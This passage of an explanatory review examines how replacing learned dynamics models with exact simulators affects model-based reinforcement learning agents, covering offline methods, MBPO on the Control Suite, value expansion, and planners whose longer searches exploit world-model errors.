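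The idea comes from model-free offline methods, which use it to counter overrated actions that are missing from the recordings, such as the walker's lunge. Rollouts inside a model let the policy try such actions, but because the rollouts stop early, some states are overrated instead.

On the nine sets of recordings in the table, RAVL averages 93.8 with learned dynamics and 96.0 with true dynamics, and its lowest score with true dynamics is 76.4. The swap-in effect of exact dynamics is therefore a loss of 58 points for the agent with the uncertainty penalty and a gain of 2 for RAVL, which uses pessimistic values. Both numbers depend on the rest of the agent as well as the dynamics model. The comparison slightly favours RAVL because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of its diversity term for the true dynamics, raising it from 1 to 200 on Walker2d medium-expert. The other agent could not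 benefit from similar retuning, because its uncertainty penalty is zero with true dynamics whatever its weight.

They conclude that the older penalties worked by accident, because a dynamics ensemble and a value ensemble both tend to disagree in places far from the recordings. Their evidence is the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value estimates, which was 0.49 on Hopper mixed, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, so the penalty is at best a rough detector of edge-of-reach states.

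Sims and colleagues say their whole analysis is limited because learned models of these robots are already very accurate over short rollouts, which leaves little room for model error to do harm. The gain of only 2 points from perfect dynamics is consistent with this. In harder environments, both problems may occur together. When they applied RAVL to control from camera images, they also kept the uncertainty penalty because it improved the results, and the average score rose only from 35.5 to 37.6.

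### Values of states that do not exist

Four years earlier, in *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) had described a similar failure in Dyna agents, with a different source of bad targets. They call a state hallucinated if the model predicts it but the environment can never produce it. The agent cannot visit such a state, so real experience never corrects its value. They hypothesize that updating the values of real states towards those of simulated states misleads the policy.

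Their test case is Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a ring of cells around the edge that the agent can never enter. A network that has learned that "west" moves the agent one cell left nearly everywhere will probably predict the same next to the ring. Jafferjee and colleagues added this one mistake to a perfect model and gave every cell a high initial value. This is close to a swap-out test, since the dynamics are otherwise exact.

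All the tested versions of Dyna that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states stopped improving early, and their agents walked towards the border instead of the goal. Plain Q-learning, which uses no model, did not fail this way, so the damage came from the updates on predicted transitions. Two other versions of Dyna used a backward model, which predicts what state might have come before a real one, and updated the value of that simulated earlier state towards the value of the real one. These versions learned faster than Q-learning despite the flaw in the model.

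The same division appeared with learned models on three small control tasks, but a later, longer version of the paper reports exceptions. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, most versions, including some that updated towards simulated states, beat Q-learning when the model was trained in advance. On Puddle World, one of the supposedly safe versions did worse than Q-learning. Continuing to train the model during learning did not reliably remove the problem. One reason is that a hallucinated value can be too low, so the agent avoids the area and never collects the data that would correct the model.

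Hallucinated states and edge-of-reach states both cause an update to use a value that nothing has corrected, but they lead to opposite predictions about an oracle swap. In Borderworld, a perfect model would never predict a border cell, so replacing the flawed model would fix the agent. Edge-of-reach states are real states that the robot could visit if the rollout continued, and a perfect model leads to them just as readily. An agent with a learned model can have both problems, and exact dynamics would remove only the hallucinated states.

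### Longer rollouts

If stopping early is the problem, letting rollouts run on should help even without a penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extended the analysis of edge-of-reach states and tested this. Applied along a rollout of H steps, the updates give the starting state a target of

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1)r̂_H + γ^H Q(last state)

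The final estimate is the part of the target most likely to be too high, and its weight shrinks as H grows. With γ = 0.99 it keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 and 8 per cent after 256. The rest of the target is predicted rewards, which are fairly reliable if the model is good.

Their agent, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty. It uses the ensemble's disagreement only to end a rollout when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, which by default is the highest disagreement anywhere in the recordings. Rollouts commonly last 64 to 512 steps. Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold, which ended rollouts sooner, and changed nothing else.

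| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the recordings | Average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 |
| 99 | 45.1 |
| 90 | 22.5 |

At the lowest threshold, scores on 16 datasets fell to 5 or below, and the estimated values were far higher than the returns the agents earned. This experiment tests early stopping more cleanly than the oracle swap does, because the dynamics model stays the same and there is no penalty to lose. However, Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for the longest rollouts and reused them for the shorter ones. That may exaggerate the differences, though it seems unlikely to account for scores near zero. Their agent also differs from MOBILE in having a memory of the episode and an ensemble of 100 models. Because they used only learned models, the study supports the mechanism but doesn't replicate the true-dynamics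 swap.

When they put a mild penalty back, the average score hardly changed, at 79.8 or 80.4 depending on the penalty's strength. The strongest penalty they tried reduced it to 57.4. The penalty had prevented collapse with short rollouts, but it gives no average benefit with long ones. Its effect still varies a good deal between datasets. On Hopper medium, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The penalty may be guarding there against model errors, or against overestimates that long rollouts have not removed, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

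These results also suggest an objection to the original swap. Sims and colleagues kept rollouts at a length that suits a learned model, but such rollouts are short because prediction errors accumulate, and a perfect model makes none. Anyone who had a perfect model would run rollouts to the end of the episode, which would turn the procedure into online training. The collapse therefore shows what happens when exact dynamics replace the learned model and the rest of the method stays the same. It still matters for gradual improvements, because an engineer who upgrades a learned model has no obvious sign that the rollout length is now wrong and cannot safely retune it by trial in offline training.

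*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a dilemma in which short rollouts accumulate bias from bootstrapping and long ones accumulate error from the dynamics model. The long rollouts of Ni and colleagues depended on an architectural change that keeps the model's predictions within bounds. Without it, predicted states on HalfCheetah diverged after about 10 steps. A more accurate dynamics model can thus help with edge-of-reach states after all, provided that researchers use the accuracy to extend the rollouts.

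Much of the field still works with the older account. *VIPO* (2025) describes offline model-based learning as fitting a model, penalising its uncertainty and solving the resulting pessimistic problem, and says that success depends on the model's accuracy. Its method had the best average on D4RL locomotion in the comparison by Ni and colleagues, 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1, so penalising uncertainty remains competitive when the model is learned.

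*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) builds the pessimism into the dynamics model itself. It trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest among a set of plausible ones, and proves that Q-values stay bounded during rollouts if two error terms stay bounded. Replacing such a model with a simulator would again remove both an inaccurate prediction and a safeguard on the value function. The evidence for the collapse under true dynamics still appears to rest on the experiments of Sims and colleagues, who did six training runs for each set of recordings.

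## Perfect dynamics in online training

The hopping robot learned from recordings, so it could never visit the states it had overrated. An online agent can visit such states and correct its values from what happens there, so exact dynamics should be much safer in online training. In experiments, some online agents that failed completely with a learned model have succeeded with exact dynamics. But exact dynamics have helped less than expected, and one kind of agent did slightly better with the learned model.

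### MBPO and SAC on two benchmarks

SAC (soft actor-critic) is a model-free method that adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. MBPO in its usual form is SAC with extra training data from model rollouts, which start from states in the replay buffer, the agent's store of real experience. Without this synthetic data, MBPO is just SAC, so comparing the two shows what the data contributes.

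*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) made this comparison on two standard collections of simulated robots, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the same physics engine and have similar tasks, including hoppers, walkers and humanoids. For every real step, the paper's version of MBPO generated 400 synthetic transitions, each one step long. Synthetic data made up 95 per cent of every training batch, so a batch of 256 had about 13 real transitions.

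MBPO matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks. With the same settings on fifteen Control Suite tasks, it never beat SAC and often learned more slowly. On six of those fifteen, it never improved on its initial random policy, although SAC learned all six.

The dynamics model seemed the most likely cause of the failures. One-step rollouts keep errors from accumulating, but on the failing tasks the error in a single step was already large. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the length of the error vector by the length of the true target. This ratio settled well below 25 per cent on the Gym tasks, but above 25 per cent on the failing Control Suite tasks. For the hoppers it settled above 100 per cent, which is worse than predicting zero for everything.

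They then varied the share of synthetic data on hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, two tasks in which the robot only has to stand. The agent's return fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a small share reduced it severely. They also tried 174 combinations of model settings, such as network size, learning rate and retraining frequency, in 441 training runs. Some combinations reduced the model's error, but none led to consistent learning.

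Aligned Latent Models, another Dyna-style method, has the same problem as MBPO. It failed on the same six tasks and learned well without its synthetic data. But DreamerV3, which is also Dyna-style, does very well on the Control Suite, so the problem doesn't affect all such methods.

No single difference between the benchmarks accounts for it either. Gym usually ends an episode when the robot falls, but the Control Suite does not. In an earlier experiment that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite, MBPO failed on Gym's hopper without this rule. Yet MBPO does fairly well on the Control Suite's walker, where episodes don't end early either. The benchmarks also differ in reward scale, the stiffness and damping of some robots' joints, and the numerical method that advances the simulation.

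### The perfect-model test

To test whether model error explained the failures, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil changed the simulator so that it could restart from any state. They then used it in place of MBPO's ensemble predictions. The simulator started from a state in the replay buffer, applied the current policy's action and returned the true outcome. They kept every other setting the same, including the one-step rollouts.

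This is a retrained swap that replaces two components. MBPO's ensemble predicts the reward as well as the next state, so using the simulator instead makes both the dynamics model and the reward model exact.

The test covered six Control Suite tasks, with six training runs each. MBPO had shown promise on some tasks and failed on others. Where the learned model had prevented any learning, the agent improved with the perfect model. The swap-in effect was therefore clearly positive on those tasks, and model error had been hurting performance. But on four of the six tasks, the agent with the perfect model still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

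That is a poor result for an agent with so much more information. Sample efficiency counts only the steps an agent takes in the environment, not the transitions from the restarted simulator. In 100,000 counted steps, SAC collects 100,000 true transitions, while MBPO with a perfect model has about 40 million more available.

The extra transitions are less useful than one would expect from their number. Each one starts from a state the agent has already visited and shows the result of a different action there, but the rollout then stops, so the critic has to supply the value of the final state. Some of these final states may be edge-of-reach states, although an online agent can visit them later and correct their values. Nobody has repeated the test with longer rollouts or with correct values at the final states, so we don't know whether relying on the critic's values is what held the agent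 back.

The number of training updates may also matter. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe SAC as making one update per environment step and MBPO as making twenty, but their table of settings lists twenty for both. If SAC did make only one, the agent with the perfect model also made twenty times as many updates per step, and that alone can destabilise a critic.

### Critic values and network resets

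The next checks were for faults outside the model. Control Suite rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a true value must lie between 0 and 100, apart from SAC's bonus for unpredictability. On many of the failing tasks, MBPO's critic either gave values of around −10⁸ or settled near zero. On the quadruped tasks, its values were too high.

With the perfect model, the extreme underestimates largely went away, so model error had caused most of them. Blame is hard to assign in an induced failure like this because the critic was visibly faulty, but the fault came from the data it trained on. Repairing the critic directly did not solve the problem either. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and so limits how extreme its outputs can become. The critic's values became more reasonable, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

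Another possible explanation was loss of plasticity. A network that trains for a long time on changing data can lose some of its ability to learn anything new, and periodically resetting its weights restores that ability. Resetting the dynamics ensemble every 20,000 steps made no difference, but resetting the actor, the critic and SAC's other learned parts at the same interval helped on some tasks. On both quadruped tasks, MBPO went from learning nothing to beating ordinary SAC by a wide margin. On humanoid-walk it improved but stayed below SAC, and on the other tasks it still learned nothing.

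SAC with the same resets did better than MBPO with resets on most tasks, so the resets did not fix the problem with synthetic data itself.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap between the two benchmarks was fundamental and that current techniques could not close it. The perfect-model test was a large part of their evidence. If even an exact model did not reliably beat SAC, training the model better did not seem a promising way to fix MBPO.

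### Two faults in the model's training

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) then traced most of the failures to how MBPO trains its model.

Their first difficulty was that the faults reinforce each other. An agent that cannot stand collects only data on falling over, so its model trains on nothing else, and the agent keeps failing. To study the model without this loop, they took the replay buffer of a SAC agent that had learned well and gave it to MBPO's ensemble a little at a time, as though the agent were collecting the data. They did this for Gym's walker, where MBPO works, and for humanoid-stand, where it doesn't.

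On humanoid-stand, the ensemble predicted rewards close to zero, although the buffer contained many that were much higher. The cause was a mismatch of scale. One network predicts the reward and all the state variables together and tries to reduce a single combined error. Suppose a joint's speed changes by about 10 in each step and the reward is 0.5. Under a plain squared-error loss, a 10 per cent mistake about the joint costs 1, while predicting no reward at all costs only 0.25. A humanoid has many joints, so the network can reduce its loss far more by working on them than by learning the reward. (MBPO's actual loss also involves predicted variances, but it too depends on the relative scales.)

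The critic then learned mainly from transitions in which standing up earned almost no reward. The fix is to rescale each target by its running mean and spread in the replay buffer, so that the reward counts as much as any joint. This almost eliminated the reward error. The critic's values rose, and MBPO improved at the humanoid-stand task for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC.

The other fault is in the prediction target. Like many dynamics models, MBPO's predicts the change in state, *s'* − *s*, and adds it to the current state. This is usually easier than predicting *s'* directly because most variables change little in a single step. Each network also outputs a variance, an estimate of its uncertainty. On humanoid-stand this variance was much higher than on Gym's walker, and it fell sharply when the network predicted *s'* directly.

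The fall in variance is weaker evidence than it looks. If the variance refers to rescaled targets, the same absolute error will look smaller when the targets are states than when they are changes in state, because states usually vary more. The agent's returns, which are a better test, also rose.

To separate the two repairs, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained agents with all four combinations on seven Control Suite tasks, with three training runs for each setting:

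| | Model predicts the change in state | Model predicts the next state directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets not rescaled** | close to random | close to random |
| **Targets rescaled** | modest improvement, returns still low | strong returns on five of the seven tasks |

The combination is called FTFL, for "Fixing That Free Lunch". In the main comparison, with six training runs per task, FTFL beat SAC on humanoid-stand, humanoid-walk, humanoid-run, quadruped-walk and quadruped-run. It also kept MBPO's good performance on the six Gym tasks.

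Neither repair would have looked important by itself. Direct prediction alone has almost no effect, so an engineer who tried it first would probably have dropped it. Once the targets are rescaled, however, adding direct prediction raises returns from low to better than SAC's. The interaction between the repairs is large and positive on those five tasks. One likely reason is that both faults enter the same bootstrapped target, r̂ + γQ(ŝ',a'). If the predicted reward is always near zero, the critic learns that every action has a value near zero, even when the predicted next state is accurate. If the reward is right but the next state is wrong, the target includes the value of a state the robot would not have reached.

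This also complicates the division of an agent into components. The reward model was poor because it shared a network and a loss with the dynamics model, whose larger targets dominated that loss. Installing the exact reward formula would have removed the first fault and correctly shown that the error was in the reward model, but it would not have shown why the reward model was poor.

Blame is even harder to apportion on the quadruped tasks. In the first paper, resetting the actor and critic was enough for MBPO to beat ordinary SAC, with all the model's faults still in place. In the second, repairing the model was enough, with no resets. A team that tried only one of these fixes would have good evidence for blaming the part it fixed, whether that was the model or the actor and critic.

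### Safeguards and the remaining failures

Many methods derived from MBPO try to use only model predictions with low uncertainty. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of them on humanoid-stand. M2AC keeps the half of the synthetic transitions on which the ensemble disagrees least and lowers their rewards according to the remaining disagreement. MACURA rejects any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold, so it can in principle reject them all. With the original model, neither agent improved on a random policy, but both learned with the repaired model.

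Disagreement among the networks is a poor way to detect an error they all share. If they all wrongly predict a reward near zero, they agree. MACURA's measure compares only their predictions of the next state, so it cannot detect the reward error. M2AC's penalty further lowers rewards that are already too low.

The test of MACURA used a lenient threshold, though. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil set it at five times the running average of the 95th percentile of disagreement, so it probably rejected very few of the faulty model's transitions. They took that multiple from the method's original settings for Gym's humanoid, and the original multiples for other tasks range from 0.3 to 30. A stricter threshold would have brought the agent closer to SAC, which does learn the task.

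FTFL still failed on two of the seven tasks, hopper-stand and hopper-hop. The repairs corrected the rewards and reduced the variance there too, but the agent's progress stalled. One cause seems to be a contact sensor in the hopper's foot, whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. The model predicts each variable as a single bell-shaped distribution, which suits a reading that varies smoothly but not one that may be either zero or large. Without the sensor, FTFL matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so something else is also wrong in hopper-hop.

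### Whether an imperfect model beat a perfect one

In one paper, a perfect model did not consistently beat SAC on four of six tasks, while in the other, a learned model with two repairs beat it on five of seven. These results seem paradoxical because, if the tasks were the same, the learned model would have done better than the perfect one.

The two experiments overlap only partly. In discussing the perfect-model results, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil name hopper and walker tasks. MBPO did reasonably well on the Control Suite's walker tasks from the start, and none of them is among the seven tasks that FTFL set out to repair. The hopper appears in both experiments, and neither the perfect model nor the repaired one enabled MBPO to match SAC on it. The repaired model's clear successes were on humanoids and quadrupeds, for which the discussion of perfect models reports no separate result.

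The counts alone don't establish a contradiction either. The four disappointing tasks could include the two hopper tasks, where FTFL also failed, and others where MBPO had never failed. They could also include a humanoid task where FTFL succeeded.

The two papers also count the failures differently. The first reports that MBPO failed to improve on six of the fifteen tasks, but the second cites it as reporting seven. The second paper lists all seven tasks by name, so the discrepancy does not affect its own result of five successes in seven.

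Success is also measured differently. The perfect-model result concerns sample efficiency, which is how quickly an agent improves, while the summary of FTFL's results gives returns as a percentage of SAC's. An agent can outperform SAC on one of these measures without outperforming it on the other.

However, the experiments have a lot in common. The second paper builds on the first paper's code, and both use the same default settings and one-step rollouts. In both, the other components learn alongside the new model, so the difference between frozen and retrained swaps is not a factor. One more set of runs, with the simulator as the model on all seven tasks, would be enough to settle the question.

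A repaired model could in principle do better than a perfect one. Small errors vary the training data, which sometimes stops a critic from overfitting, and a learned model may smooth out collisions that are hard to learn from. But there is some evidence against this. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil widened the ensemble's networks from 200 to 400 units per layer, FTFL improved further on the humanoid tasks. If the wider networks were more accurate, accuracy was still helping. Nobody seems to have shown a repaired model beating a perfect one on the same task.

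The later results overturn the stronger reading of the perfect-model test, that MBPO's trouble on the Control Suite went beyond its model. On five tasks, MBPO beat SAC after changes only to the model's training, with the actor, the critic and the rollout length unchanged. Part of the mistake was applying a result from one mixture of tasks to the whole benchmark.

### Value expansion with exact dynamics

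MBPO trains the agent on predicted transitions as if they were real. Value expansion relies on the model less, because it still trains the critic on real transitions and uses the model only to improve the targets. After a real transition to *s'*, the agent rolls the model forward H steps under its current policy, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the critic's value only for the last state. At H = 0 there is no rollout, and the agent is plain SAC.

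In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Daniel Palenicek and colleagues tested how much this method would gain from a perfect model. They used the simulator as the perfect model and compared it with a learned ensemble like MBPO's on five control tasks: balancing a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a hopper, a walker and a half-cheetah. They tested horizons of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, with nine training runs for each setting. They later extended the paper as *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*.

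At a given horizon, the agents with exact and learned dynamics improved at nearly the same rate. In the first paper, Palenicek and colleagues describe the learned model's disadvantage as barely visible on most tasks. The extended paper pools results across tasks, which makes small differences easier to see. In the pooled results, exact dynamics raised final performance by up to about 20 per cent over both plain SAC and the learned model. The effect of swapping in exact dynamics was therefore small but probably not zero.

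Lengthening the rollout usually helped up to a horizon of five steps, though each added step helped less than the one before. Beyond five there was no further gain, and some agents did worse. The plateau appeared even though the simulator makes no errors, so accumulating model errors, the usual explanation, cannot be its cause. The extended paper adds tests on four small versions of Atari games, using an agent with only a value function and horizons up to 10. Value expansion did not help in these games, even with exact dynamics.

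Palenicek and colleagues then looked at the targets themselves. They took 25 snapshots of ordinary SAC agents in training, computed targets at each horizon for states in the replay buffer, and compared them with simulated returns over 300 steps. The average target hardly changed with the horizon. In other words, the critic's estimates for these states were already about right on average, so replacing the first few steps with exact predictions had little left to correct. (In the offline experiment of Sims and colleagues, by contrast, the critic's value for the last state could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.)

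Longer rollouts increased the variance of the targets, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Palenicek and colleagues tested whether this noise was cancelling a benefit of the longer rollouts. In one experiment they switched to an agent with a deterministic policy, and in another they averaged 30 rollouts for each of the critic's targets. The plateau remained in both. Changing the discount did not remove it either, though they tried that only on the pendulum.

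### When exact dynamics give worse gradients

The same studies include a second use of the rollouts, actor expansion, in which exact dynamics offered no advantage. Here the agent improves its policy by calculating how a small change in each action would alter the total over the next H steps, which requires following the effect of the change through every predicted state.

Here longer horizons often ruined the agent, whether the dynamics were learned or exact. In the pooled results, agents trained with a learned model improved slightly faster than those trained with the simulator. On the half-cheetah, the variance of the actor's gradients exploded at horizons of 3 or more with the simulator, but only at 20 or more with the learned model.

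The calculation multiplies the sensitivities of successive states, each of which measures how much a state changes when the previous state changes slightly. When a foot hits the ground, a tiny change in its height can make a large difference to what follows. If each sensitivity is around 3, the effect of a change grows about 27-fold in three steps and about 59,000-fold in ten. A neural network may smooth out such collisions, which would explain why its gradients stay usable for longer, but Palenicek and colleagues do not test this explanation.

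The simulator still predicts the next state better than the learned model does. But the actor also relies on the gradients of those predictions, and exact gradients can be harder to learn from than approximate ones. Using the simulator can therefore make the agent worse even when the policy visits no new states and the critic makes no new errors.

### What a near-zero effect means for blame

The value expansion studies conclude that model accuracy does not limit these agents and that something else does. The first claim is well supported for critic expansion on the tasks they used. An engineer who spends a year making the dynamics more accurate for such an agent should expect little improvement. Palenicek and colleagues caution that a poor model can still do harm. Their result covers only the step from current learned models to a perfect one.

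The result is stronger because the experiments include a baseline with no model, H = 0, which is plain SAC. They therefore measure how much the whole technique contributes as well as how much the model's errors reduce performance. Palenicek and colleagues also tested Retrace, which lengthens the targets with recorded trajectories and corrects for their having come from an older policy. Retrace needs no dynamics model, yet it did about as well as critic expansion with a learned model and ran up to 15 times faster at a horizon of five. On these tasks, then, the agents had little need for a model, however accurate.

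The bottleneck is harder to locate because the studies vary the dynamics, the horizon, the noise in the targets and the discount, but never substitute an exact value function or an optimal policy. A near-zero effect from replacing one component is not evidence that any particular other component is to blame.

A near-zero effect also doesn't show that the replaced component had no faults. The learned version may already be good enough, which seems to be part of the explanation here. But a gain in one place may also cancel a loss in another, or some other fault may prevent the improvement from showing. The last of these happened in the FTFL ablation. Replacing residual prediction with direct prediction of the next state had almost no effect while the targets were on the wrong scales, but a large effect once the scales were corrected. Residual prediction was therefore a real problem, even though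 the first result didn't reveal it.

Whether the result extends to other methods is also uncertain. The perfect-model test on the Control Suite shows that a Dyna-style agent doesn't necessarily benefit without limit from a perfect model if the rest of the agent is unchanged. Palenicek and colleagues left such agents out because they considered it trivial that a perfect model could help them without limit. Unlimited benefit is still plausible for an agent redesigned around the simulator, which could practise whole episodes there without taking any real steps.

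Finally, a near-zero effect is a finding about one learned model, and other models with the same measured accuracy may behave quite differently. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave early evidence of this. Engineers train a dynamics model to assign high likelihood to observed next states but use it to earn reward, and improving the first doesn't always improve the second. Lambert and colleagues call this objective mismatch. They compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 models of a half-cheetah. Models that assigned higher likelihood to an expert's trajectories tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. They found no clear trend when they measured likelihood on data from the whole range of states.

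They then tried to build a bad model that would pass the accuracy test. They started from a cart-and-pole model with which a planner earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The planner's reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood, and so its score on the accuracy test, rose slightly. The expert trajectories for this task score above 179. If exact dynamics brought the planner to 179, the swap-in effect would be 3 points for the original model and 81 for the altered one.

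## Longer search against a fixed world model

In the experiments so far, researchers improved the dynamics model. They can also improve the planner by letting it search longer, which is a cleaner test because they can do it without retraining any part of the agent. If each component contributed a fixed amount to performance, a longer search would help or, at worst, make no difference.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran this test on three published world models and found that a longer search often produced worse plans. The paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

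### The cross-entropy method

A world model here is a dynamics model that works from camera images. DINO-WM, the main one in the study, passes each image through a fixed vision network and predicts how the resulting features will change over a block of five actions. The user sets the task with a picture of the goal. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which is the distance in feature space between their predicted outcome and that picture. The agent has no learned reward model or value function.

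On the Wall task, the agent has to get through a door between two rooms. A plan consists of five blocks, or 25 actions. The cross-entropy method (CEM), with the settings published for these models, finds one as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
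4. Refit the mean and spread of the distribution to those 30.
5. Repeat for 30 iterations, then return the mean as the plan.

Refitting lets the search move far from where it began. Suppose a plan were a single number, the first distribution had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model predicted a lower cost for every larger number. The best tenth of the first sample would average about 1.75, the best tenth of the second about 2.5, and the mean would rise towards 3. Only about 1 in 700 draws from the first distribution would exceed 3. The search can therefore end among actions that it rarely sampled at first and for which the model may have had little training data.

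### Success after each iteration

Benchmarks usually execute only the plan that the search returns. On 148 Wall problems, Tian and colleagues reset the simulator after every search iteration and executed the current plan. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, measured on the image that the simulator reached, began to rise after iteration 11.

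The declines were smaller with LeWM, another world model. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

The search keeps sequences that are really good and sequences whose cost the model underestimates (the optimizer's curse again). To see which kind was more common on Wall, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration and compared predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, an average of 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 per cent did, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error. One likely reason is that the candidates become more alike as the distribution narrows, which shrinks the real differences between them but not necessarily the errors.

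Tripling the number of candidates in each iteration raised success after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.45 on Wall but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.59 on Cube. On Wall, then, the harm from longer search came more from repeated refitting than from the number of candidates.

### The adversarial rate

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. The term comes from image recognition, where someone can optimise an image until a classifier is confident it shows a cat, although it looks nothing like one.

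A planner's adversarial rate is the fraction of problems that its final plan fails, among those that its plan solved after at least one iteration. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52 per cent. The study covers thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some use MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which resembles CEM but averages the candidates with weights that depend on their costs.

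| Task | World model | Adversarial rate with CEM (problems lost, of those solved) | Adversarial rate with MPPI (problems lost, of those solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
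| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The share of solved problems lost depends on the combination of planner, world model and task. CEM with DINO-WM lost 52 per cent on Wall but none on PushT, where the agent pushes a block into place, or on PointMaze. Those two tasks had about 50 problems each, so the true rates there could still be as high as 6 per cent. CEM with JEPA-WM lost 14 per cent on Wall.

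The measure probably overstates the damage, because it counts every problem that any of the planner's 30 plans solved. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems at some iteration, but the best single iteration solved only about 83, and the final plan solved 58. Stopping at that best iteration would therefore have solved about 25 more problems, although the final plan failed 64 that an earlier one had solved. Some of those 64 may have been lucky successes that a small change in the plan would have undone.

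### Earlier evidence and gradient planners

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, had already described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model, and warned that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. They compared the reward a model predicted during a search with the reward the same actions actually earned. The two stayed close on a cart and pole, which has one control, but diverged on the half-cheetah, which has six. The gap there was larger when the planner used Adam, a gradient method that calculates how a small change in each action would alter the predicted reward and adjusts all the actions accordingly.

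To fix this, they penalized unfamiliar trajectories. They trained a second network to remove noise from recorded trajectories, and treated a large correction by this network as a sign that a plan was unlike anything in the data. On the half-cheetah, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, though the standard deviations were around 3,000. Adam failed completely without the penalty and reached a return of 12,796 with it.

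Gradient planners therefore came to look riskier than other planners. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tracked the gap between predicted and true distance to the goal on PointMaze. The gap grew steadily under gradient planning and stayed near zero under CEM, which they judged more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found no adversarial plans from CEM on PointMaze, but their results on other tasks suggest that the conclusion about CEM does not extend much beyond PointMaze.

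### Why the bad plans are hard to recognise

Some adversarial plans use actions larger than any in the training data. One precaution is to clip every action to the range of that data. On Wall, clipping reduced the adversarial rate from 52 to 37 per cent and raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the actions were out of range and the plans failed by combining ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the rate from 7 to 1 per cent, but success also fell, from 0.77 to 0.70. A planner can lower its adversarial rate just by solving fewer problems.

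Another precaution is a novelty score, which flags a plan if its predicted states are unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several on problems that CEM had solved at some point. They measured how often a failing plan scored higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the distance from the last predicted state to its nearest neighbour in the training data, the result was 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

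These scores fail because they are based on the prediction, and the search has already selected for predictions that end near the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, but the planned actions do not lead to that state.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose checking the planned actions against the predicted states. They train a small network on pairs of real images to estimate which actions led from the first image to the second. During planning, they apply the network to each pair of consecutive predicted states and penalise any mismatch between its estimates and the planned actions.

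Two states five actions apart do not reveal each action. Moving three units and then one ends in the same place as moving one and then three. On tasks like Wall, the states determine only the sum of the actions, so the network estimates that. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + λ × average over blocks of (estimated sum − planned sum)²

where λ is adjusted at each iteration to keep the two terms on comparable scales. Suppose the first block of a plan adds up to 10 units to the right, but the predicted states look like the start and end of a 6-unit move. The squared mismatch for that block is 16. A plan whose actions match its predicted states incurs almost no penalty.

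The penalty only has to change the ranking among candidate plans for the same problem. It does not need to identify bad plans in general, which no score did reliably.

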